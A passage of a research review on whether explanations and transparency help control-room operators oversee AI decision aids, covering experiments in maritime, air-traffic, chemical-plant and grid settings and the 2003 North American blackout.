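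*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a simulator study of nautical students and licensed navigators. The researchers added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations to the display and measured situation awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the added layers did not improve awareness uniformly, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If seeing the system's plan clearly encourages navigators to be passive, they may oversee the system less well even though they like the display.

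Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified version of the task to test whether people follow imperfect advice from a decision aid. Under the navigation rules, one of two ships on a collision course has to give way and pass behind the other, and the navigator has to weigh a safe distance against a short detour. The researchers told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used for its recommendations. This made them follow the aid more, and their performance improved.

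An operator can make fewer errors overall while overseeing the AI less well. In the invented example of 1,000 recommendations, explanations nearly halved the operator's errors but led the operator to accept more faulty advice. An experiment therefore has to report responses to sound and faulty advice separately to show how transparency affected oversight.

### Air traffic controllers and the heatmap

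Cartocci and colleagues compared their heatmap of good and bad flight paths with a plain display of the best solution. They recruited 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years of operational experience. The other ten were students in the last stage of their training. Everyone used both displays, in random order, with a warm-up before each test scenario.

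The researchers measured workload with electrodes on the scalp. They divided the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, by the strength of another at the back, which falls. They also used brain activity to estimate acceptance, and asked the participants whether they would like to use the tool and whether it would improve their work. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the heatmap really had no effect:

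| Outcome | With the heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---:|
| Workload (brain activity) | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance (brain activity) | No clear difference | 0.070 |
| Perceived effect on work performance | No difference | 0.620 |

The first two results narrowly pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With four outcomes, a common correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and none of the results would pass it. The effect on workload was also small. The display accounted for 1.6% of the variation in the measurements, while about 90% came from individual differences unrelated to the display or expertise.

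Even a solid drop in workload would be hard to interpret, because the study measured workload and attitudes but not whether controllers could distinguish a good solution from a poor one. The heatmap may have made it easier to see why a solution was safe, so controllers could check it with less effort. Or it may have looked so convincing that they checked less.

In the questionnaires, the heatmap's effect on willingness to use the tool did not differ significantly between experts and students. In the interviews, however, the experts favoured the plain display, while the students generally preferred the heatmap. The experts found the plain display simple and close to the tools they already had, and they worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. With only 11 experts and 10 students, the statistical analysis could easily have missed a real difference between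 the groups.

Controllers, especially students, sometimes began to doubt their own solution when the AI proposed a different one. This doubt is useful when the controller is wrong, but when the AI is wrong, it might lead a student to give up a sound plan for a bad one. Many participants thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning, when there is time to study it, than for live traffic.

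### Which explanations operators ask for

Cartocci and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that controllers value explanations most when they have to document a decision or when the AI disagrees with them. If the AI proposes what they would have done anyway, an explanation is often unnecessary and may overload them. So a display could stay simple by default and give reasons on request, which would suit both the experts and the students at ENAC.

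This would not catch mistakes that the controller and the AI share, because the controller has no reason to ask for an explanation when the two agree. For example, a grid operator who has forgotten about the maintenance crew will not question a recommendation that also fails to account for it. Automatic checks protect better against shared mistakes because they run whether or not anyone asks for them.

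Some controllers wanted an AI system that learns their personal style. The experts complained that the algorithm did not fully capture their strategies, such as spreading the inconvenience of a conflict over several flights. Cartocci and colleagues regard personalised advice as a promising idea for the future, and point to research showing that controllers share certain principles but apply them differently.

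Personalised advice might make oversight easier. A controller who would normally turn the second aircraft can quickly check a proposal to do so, and an unusual proposal would stand out. But controllers would probably also accept more of this advice whether or not it was sound, and a system that learns from a controller can reproduce that controller's bad habits. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment with faulty advice in both familiar and unfamiliar styles. If controllers caught fewer faults when the advice matched their style, personalisation would be increasing acceptance of the tool at the expense of safety.

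*Human-centered Explainable-AI* comes from EXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that tested a prototype on site with control-room operators in copper mining and paper manufacturing. The prototype explained the outputs of neural networks that analyse sensor readings over time. Feature importance, a standard explanation method that ranks the inputs much as a SHAP chart does, was not enough on its own, because the operators needed explanations suited to the person and the situation. For example, a shift operator may want to know what to check first, while a process engineer may want to know which sensor caused the alarm.

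The on-site tests are valuable because the participants are working operators. However, the tests show what operators ask for, which isn't always what helps them most. In van de Merwe and colleagues' study, navigators understood more with the richer displays but took longer. Designers should therefore draw different conclusions from the same request depending on whether the deadline is fifty minutes or one minute.

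### A simulated chemical plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Twenty-three worked without AI support and 25 with it. In one scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control fails. In another, the tank's main nitrogen supply fails. In the hardest, a fault in the cooling system threatens to overheat the reactor, and the operator has to keep its temperature down while a colleague goes out to repair the fault.

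The AI support combines two models, using the first to limit the second, which is a black box. The first is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities based largely on the physical equations of the process. It identifies the fault and recommends a range for a setting. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, suggests an exact value, which the system uses only if it lies within that range. In the first scenario, the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned model suggests 5.6. If it suggested 9, the system would ignore the suggestion. The operator therefore never sees values outside the range and doesn't have to catch them.

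| Measure | Group with AI support, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Reaction and response times | Faster in two scenarios, no difference in the hardest |
| Situation awareness, own rating afterwards (SART) | No difference |
| Situation awareness, questions during the task | Lower |
| Workload questionnaire, overall | No difference |
| Frustration | Lower |

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results, as they did in the review. When the researchers interrupted with questions about the plant, the people with AI support scored lower, but they rated their own awareness about as high as the others did. They seem not to have realised that they knew less. If the same is true of professional operators, a company has to test them, not just ask them, to find out whether an assistant is reducing their situation awareness.

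Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people using the system relied on it too much, while those who followed the ordinary procedures were slower but learned more about the problem. They recommend AI support mainly when there is no time for the procedures. This makes sense for speed, but operators would then depend on the AI most when they have the least opportunity to check it.

The paper also says that the AI support reduced workload, but its data provide little evidence for this. Of the six parts of the questionnaire, only frustration differed between the groups. The other evidence, based on 31 participants, is a lower average heart rate among the people with AI support, but the difference was borderline in one statistical test and not significant in another. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022)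 points out that earlier studies found that greater mental load sometimes raises the heart rate and sometimes lowers it.

Participants received some imperfect advice. In the second scenario, the system first identifies a control valve as the cause, then ten seconds later, when the problem persists, identifies the nitrogen supply instead. In the third, its first remedy doesn't work, and it then tells the operator to call the supervisor. But the researchers measured how quickly participants recovered from the disturbance, not whether they noticed that the first diagnosis was wrong. The experiment also compared AI support with no support, so it does not show what difference an explanation makes.

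*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI support *increased* situation awareness and reduced perceived workload among 47 participants. The two papers share several authors, a similar AI system and quite possibly participants, so different kinds of people are unlikely to explain the contradiction. The choice of measures may explain it. The support that Abbas and colleagues tested was also part of an improved interface, which might have raised awareness by itself. Until someone explains the difference, it would be rash to claim that AI support makes operators either more or less aware.

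*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study on the same simulated plant, and it gives an idea of what can be achieved without AI. It divided 92 participants into four groups. The first had no support, the second had a system that filters out less critical alarms, the third had that system and procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both of these and AI support. The participants were mainly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, and the analysis covers 87 of them.

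Filtering the alarms made little difference in the two easier scenarios. In the hardest, which came with a flood of alarms, fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor get dangerously hot. The second group also kept the temperature under control for longer, though their adjustments were less accurate. Moving the procedures to the screen helped people respond faster in the easiest scenario but changed little else. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests comparing the first two groups, so they could expect one or two significant results by chance. They found seven, which suggests that most of these differences are real.

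An alarm filter reduced errors when operators were under the most pressure, even though it offers no explanations and doesn't require operators to trust an AI system's advice. A company that wants better control-room decisions should include such cheap measures in its comparison before concluding that it needs a more explainable AI.

### A grid operator who distrusted the assistant

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested an AI assistant for power-grid operators at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a replica of a grid control room. The assistant, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend remedies when the loss of a line or transformer would overload other equipment or push voltages outside their limits. ACAT was an early prototype, and the only participant was an expert operator with whom the researchers tried out their method. Over three days, the operator worked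 through seven scenarios on a standard test grid, both with and without ACAT. The results are unusually detailed, but they are a case study and can't be generalised to other operators.

The operator did not trust ACAT. In five of the seven scenarios, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures. ACAT referred to places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so the operator had to translate every recommendation first. It also recommended cutting off customers too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the operator solved every scenario without doing it.

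The operator seems to have overseen the system well, rejecting drastic advice and finding milder remedies that worked. The operator did this using professional knowledge and a simulator, with no explanation of how the neural network had arrived at its advice. With ACAT available, the operator ended with the grid within its limits in five of the seven scenarios, compared with four on the first attempts without it, so a lack of trust did not prevent good results. But the operator avoided the assistant in many of the scenarios, which makes them better evidence about working without AI than about overseeing it. The researchers also did not establish in advance which recommendations were faulty, so nobody can calculate how often the operator was right to accept or reject them.

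In one scenario, the loss of a transformer, the operator used ACAT despite distrusting it. After running extra checks on its recommendation, the operator reached a solution that required much less intervention in the grid than the one found earlier without ACAT. Practice explains part of the improvement, because a later attempt without ACAT was also better than the first. However, the checks took time, and the scenario lasted about 15 minutes with ACAT, compared with 8 minutes without it. The operations manual in the experiment allowed 15 minutes for correcting the most serious voltage problems, so an operator who checks this thoroughly may run out of time in a real emergency.

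In the hardest scenario, the grid was possibly one failure away from a blackout, and the simulator could not calculate the effects of further failures. The operator had only the written procedures and, in one of the two attempts, ACAT. An explanation ought to be most useful in this situation, because the operator cannot make the usual check. The operator brought the grid back within its limits with ACAT and came very close without it, but still rated trust in the procedures much higher than trust in ACAT.

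Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust in such a tool. The operator wanted better recommendations, in a form that fits how operators work. Replacing the numbers with substation names would be far easier than explaining a neural network, and it might have saved more time.

In the scenario with the worst result using ACAT, the operator found a solution in the simulator that removed all the violations, but then left out one of its switching actions on the live console, confident that the others would be enough. As a result, some equipment stayed outside its limits. This had nothing to do with trust in the AI. An operator who knew exactly why the plan worked might not have skipped the step, but a simpler safeguard would be software that compares the live actions with the tested plan and warns the operator if one is missing.

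## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

In many general experiments on AI advice, explanations made people accept more of the advice, both good and bad. People caught more errors when an explanation made the advice much easier to check, or when they knew beforehand where the AI was weak. General experiments routinely include faulty advice, but most take place online with people who have no special training. Only a few experiments with control-room operators have included it.

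### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all the studies it reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such an experiment, people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, even if they learn nothing from its explanations.

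Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or written reasons. Each group had about 100 people, who could earn a bonus by being more accurate than the AI.

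On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the admission test, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This would be a bad trade-off on a power grid, because approving a faulty layout usually does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

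The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5%. Most of its mistakes there were easy to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore learned to rely on the AI less.

Another display gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in uncertain cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer does not reveal the right one. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either. Better-written reasons alone may therefore not help a grid operator catch a bad layout.

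### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also try to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

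Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the share of answers that picked out the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt people to think |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
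| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The explained advice helped people on average but left them almost unable to find the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. Prompting people to think helped somewhat, but they still did worse than people with no AI. Deciding before seeing the advice was not significantly better than waiting for it or clicking a button to see it. Nobody in the experiment received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the explanations rather than the advice itself.

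Prompts to think helped people catch more errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed, presumably because people also rejected some good suggestions. The prompts were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A grid company that let its operators vote on displays might therefore choose the one that made their oversight worst.

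Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used a decide-first design to compare ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who received it missed it. This figure overstates how often people overlooked the explanations, because the researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

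Other results also suggest that people often only glance at explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases, and they made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. An explanation is therefore least likely to help people catch a mistake they share with the AI.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Explanations in the form of text or bar charts held their attention longest and persuaded them most. Among people with no experience of AI, a written explanation led to a switch 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They read more and changed their minds more, but hardly got better at telling good advice from bad. People who had used AI before, when given written explanations, switched 51% of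 the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. Participants' final choices were right 72% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every suggestion.

### When checking is cheap

People may ignore an explanation because reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to choose the correct exit from a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the path it had supposedly taken. If the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

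Participants in a maze experiment could accept the AI's answer, solve the maze alone or check the answer by following a drawn path. Following the path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but a lot in a large one. As this reasoning predicts, the drawn path made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also expected a reduction at 25 by 25 but did not find one.

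In later studies, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to understand. For instance, a drawn path is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned more money for correct ones. Designers can therefore reduce over-reliance by making checks easier or more worthwhile.

However, the maze experiments used unusually helpful explanations, because every wrong answer came with a path that exposed the mistake. The closest equivalent for a substation layout would be a list of simulated line loads after the switching, with any overload marked in red.

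In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw reasons for each verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then had up to five minutes to accept the verdict or ask for more research.

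People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the groups. If asking for more research counts as a rejection, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations therefore did not help people tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, or make them noticeably more likely to accept verdicts overall.

But explanations changed how people checked. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. People who trusted the AI more used the documents less. Skipping documents did no visible harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarised them and the researchers had edited the text for quality. In a control room, a fluent explanation could lead an operator to skip a simulator check that might have revealed something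 the explanation left out.

People also check evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to the evidence and did so only 10 to 28% of the time. When Warren and colleagues put the documents next to the verdict, nearly everyone opened at least one. A grid company could similarly show the result of an N−1 check beside each recommendation, so operators don't have to open another program.

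### Does an explanation have to be correct?

Engineers often judge an explanation method by how accurately it shows what a model based its answer on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this accuracy affects how well people understand a model. They showed 200 participants jagged curves that a simulated AI classified by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A highlight meant to mark that stretch overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones.

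| Correctness of the highlight | Predictions that matched the AI's answer |
|---|---:|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so explanations that were 70% correct barely helped. The difference between 85% and 100% correct explanations was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, some people predicted very well while others did little better than chance, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could describe the pattern the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. An operator may therefore sincerely report that a flawed explanation helped when it did not.

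This experiment measured how well people predicted the AI's answers, which is different from catching its errors. An operator may be able to predict when the assistant will recommend splitting a substation without knowing whether the split is safe. Still, the result weakens the case for attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, because users may gain little even from an explanation that represents the model accurately.

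### Telling people where the AI is weak

Designers can tell people in advance where a system is likely to fail, instead of explaining individual outputs. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants supervised a changing process, which is closer to control-room work than sorting reviews is. Everyone in the first experiment had AI support, but only one group learned about a specific weakness that could cause the AI to make errors. The second experiment used a more demanding task and added a third group that worked without AI.

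People who knew about the AI's weakness performed better than those who used the same AI without knowing, particularly when the AI was wrong. In the more demanding experiment, people also performed better with AI support than by hand. Knowing about the weakness made no difference to people's trust in the system once they had used it.

An operator can therefore catch more errors without trusting the AI less overall. Knowing about a specific weakness, as in the invented example of an assistant that does worse in storms, helps the operator decide where to look. In Pharmer and colleagues' navigation study, by contrast, people who learned which features a decision aid used followed its advice more. The kind of information people get about a system may matter more than the amount.

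Rieger and colleagues call their system "explainable AI", but they told participants about a limit of the system, not the reasons for an output. In the terms used here, this is transparency rather than explainability. A supplier could give this kind of information even about a complete black box. For the substation assistant, the sentence "This system has no data on where maintenance crews are working" might be enough.

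A supplier can only warn operators about weaknesses that someone has already found, and an operator who concentrates on those weaknesses might check other recommendations less.

### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

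The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). In one study of bird identification, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are better at deciding when to follow the AI. If so, a grid operator's experience may help them make that decision in a way that an explanation cannot.

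Explanations may also help more when people learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants the right answer after each decision. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30).

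One plausible reason is that people can't learn what a misleading explanation looks like if they never find out which advice was wrong. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who received both explanations and feedback, and the uncertainty range for their average includes zero. None of the studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may have caused the effect.

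In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and analysis. People working with AI again did better than people working alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

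This supports the claim that explanations help people make better decisions, though the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve oversight. Bansal and colleagues' objection still applies, since the improvement may come from following an accurate AI more often rather than from catching its errors.

### When an explanation is worth having

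Decision theory offers a way to make sense of these mixed results. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They start from the value of any piece of information V to an ideal decision-maker:

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

Here a is an action, such as approving or rejecting a layout, and s is the true state, such as whether the layout is safe. The utility u(a, s) is the score for taking action a in state s. The ideal decision-maker uses V to work out how likely each state is, then takes the action with the highest expected score. R(V) is the average of that score over the possible values of V, and R(∅) is the highest expected score without V.

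In an invented example, 10 of 100 recommended layouts are faulty. Approving a faulty layout does 50 units of harm, and rejecting a sound one does 10. With no other information, an operator should approve all of them, which does 500 units of harm, because rejecting them all would do 900. The value of a message from the assistant is the harm that it allows the operator to avoid:

| Message from the assistant | What the operator already has | Harm without the message | Harm with it | Value |
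|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Wind and the outage are raising the load", equally common with sound and faulty layouts | Nothing | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| A warning that appears with 8 of the 10 faulty layouts and 9 of the 90 sound ones | Nothing | 500 | 190 | 310 |
| The same warning | A simulator that exposes the same 8 faults without false alarms | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The message about wind may be true, but it doesn't help with this decision. The warning is very useful to an operator with no simulator, but it adds nothing if the operator has already run the check. Guo and colleagues use the term "human-complementary value" for what an explanation could add to the information people already use in their decisions.

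People may gain less than that, or even do worse with an explanation. An operator who ignores the warning gains none of the 310 units. If an operator with a simulator finds the message about wind convincing and stops running simulations, the harm rises from 100 to 500. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure the behavioural value, the actual change in people's performance when they receive an explanation.

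An explanation calculated only from a model's inputs and output is provably of no use to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can still help real people, because they overlook things, lack time or don't know how to combine what they see. It can also help if they haven't seen one of the inputs, such as the temperature of a power transformer.

This accounts for much of the pattern in the experiments. In the beer study, people could easily read the whole review, so they learned little from seeing a few of its words highlighted. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. In the large mazes, everything people needed was on the screen, but finding the way out took a lot of work, and the drawn path saved them most of it. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, people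 learned something about the AI that they might otherwise have discovered only through its mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people do badly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the real explanations may have had little or no advantage over the random ones. Perhaps any highlighting made the AI's answer more convincing, which helped because the AI was much better at the task than people were. Without the random highlights for comparison, researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to people understanding the explanations.

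Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only by letting people verify the AI's answer. They point out that even a general statement about a model's accuracy can improve decisions if it prompts people to use what they know. Rieger and colleagues' results fit Guo and colleagues' argument, since people who know about a weakness know when to look more closely, even though this knowledge doesn't verify any particular answer.

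### From online volunteers to trained operators

Trained operators differ from the people in most of these experiments in ways that could affect how well they catch errors. They know their network, have tools for checking advice and face serious consequences if they approve a bad action. Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings suggest that higher stakes encourage checking. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than others did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Baer and colleagues cite a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts more than experts.

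However, the AI in these experiments was wrong unrealistically often, from 16% of the time in the review tasks to 50% in the fact-checking study. If only one recommendation in 200 were faulty, a session with 30 recommendations would have a 14% chance of containing any fault. Checking would then seem much less worthwhile, which could offset some of the advantages of expertise.

Operators may also reject sound advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 373 people judged whether written statements were true, with help from a simulated lie detector. The more confident the AI was, the more often people rejected its judgement, especially when it said someone was lying. The researchers attribute this partly to overconfidence and partly to the social cost of accusing someone. Grid operators rarely have to accuse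 anyone, but they may feel a similar reluctance when an assistant recommends cutting off customers, even if no milder measure would save the grid.

Operators also get little feedback on their decisions. An operator who rejects a layout usually never learns whether it would have worked, and a layout that breaks the N−1 rule may cause no trouble for months because no other element fails. A training simulator can show the outcome of each accepted or rejected recommendation, including what happens in rare faults. If the pattern that Berger and colleagues found is causal, explanations would be more useful in this kind of training than on a screen that never shows whether the operator or the AI was right.

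Decide-first designs, like evaluative AI, suit planning the next day's switching better than dispatching trains minute by minute. But dispatching software could occasionally prompt the dispatcher to decide independently, which would also show whether the dispatcher can still work without its help.

Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations before choosing what to show them. A grid company could give its operators sound and flawed layouts in a simulator, record which flaws they miss, and find out what they would have needed to know to catch them. A faster N−1 check may be the best addition to the screen if operators mostly miss overloads, but if they mostly overlook where maintenance crews are working, the company should connect the work schedule to the display.

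## What oversight needs besides understanding: time, authority and skill

An operator who spots a flaw in an AI system's recommendation still has to stop it and replace it with something better before the deadline. This takes time, working controls, the authority to use them, and the skill to find another remedy. Three well-documented cases help separate these needs from the need for information. Two of them, the North American blackout of 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved conventional automation, not AI. Accident reports also leave out the days when an operator stepped in successfully, so they can show that information was not enough in a particular case, but not how often operators lack information.

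### Five minutes to decide

Every remedy has a latest moment at which an operator can still choose it, which Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide. It is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. Suppose protective equipment will disconnect an overloaded line in 15 minutes. An AI assistant recommends redispatch, which means raising the output of some power plants and lowering that of others. The plants need 10 minutes to respond, so the operator has 5 minutes to read the recommendation, check it and decide.

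If the N−1 check takes 100 seconds, as on the invented grid with 200 elements, the operator might spend the five minutes like this:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---:|
| Notice the alarm and read the recommendation | 40 |
| Enter the plan in the simulator | 60 |
| Run the N−1 check | 100 |
| Left for everything else | 100 |

The operator has time to read a two-minute explanation only by skipping the check on the plan. If the first plan fails, the operator has no time to test another redispatch, because entering and checking it takes 160 seconds. One more minute of warning would leave enough time for both checks, and so would software that runs the N−1 check before a plan reaches the screen.

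Some explanations fit the time available. A sentence naming the worst single failure takes only a few seconds to read. A chart that divides the forecast among four inputs is also quick to read, but it shows why the load is high, not whether the redispatch is safe. A full record of the factors the model used is useful only to someone reviewing the decision afterwards. Mussi and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the time available, from an executive overview to detailed logs. They also mention "progressive disclosure", in which the display starts with a short message and gives more detail on request, though only exploratory studies support it so far.

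Other remedies can be ordered later. If switching takes three minutes, the operator can wait until minute 12 to order it. Cutting off customers might take one minute and could wait until minute 14. An operator who runs out of time for redispatch therefore still has options, but they may be riskier or do more harm. A countdown for each remedy would show the operator how long each option remains available, and it would work equally well with an opaque model.

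### An alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14 the alarm software in its control room stalled, and nothing alerted the operators that it had. The rest of the system still collected accurate data, but to notice a change the operators would have had to search through many separate screens, and they did not know they needed to.

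Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines hit overgrown trees and disconnected, although they were carrying only 44% to 93% of their emergency ratings. The operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. At 15:19 a neighbouring company, AEP, confirmed to FirstEnergy that one of these lines had briefly disconnected earlier in the afternoon. A FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms.

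Much of this happened because the operators did not know the state of the grid or of the alarm software, which is a problem of transparency. A simple monitor that sounded when the software stopped might have changed what happened that afternoon, whereas an explanation of how the software chose its alarms would not have helped them.

Other failures had little to do with what the operators could see. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Its computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. The operators had a tool for checking the effects of further failures but did not use it. At around 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet the company never declared an emergency or deliberately cut off any customers.

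The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the wider blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, when a fourth major line disconnected. Within about seven minutes, the blackout had spread across much of the northeast.

From 15:45, FirstEnergy's operators had about twenty minutes, growing evidence of an emergency and the formal authority to act. But they would have had to shed 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the area's demand. The company had no automatic scheme for doing this and could disconnect few customers remotely, so staff would have had to drive out and switch off the rest. The operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies. Even with perfect information at 15:45, they might not have shed the load in time.

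People at neighbouring organisations saw part of the danger but could do little about it. At 15:35, AEP noticed an overload on a line it shared with FirstEnergy and asked the grid operator PJM to start reducing power trades that loaded the line. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line disconnected at 15:41, so the decision would have had to be made before the overload appeared. The investigators also found that the reduction would have had little effect, and that only cutting off customers in the Cleveland area, which was up to FirstEnergy, could have relieved the line. MISO, the regional coordinator, had no signed agreement giving it the necessary authority over FirstEnergy, though the Task Force thought it should have issued orders anyway.

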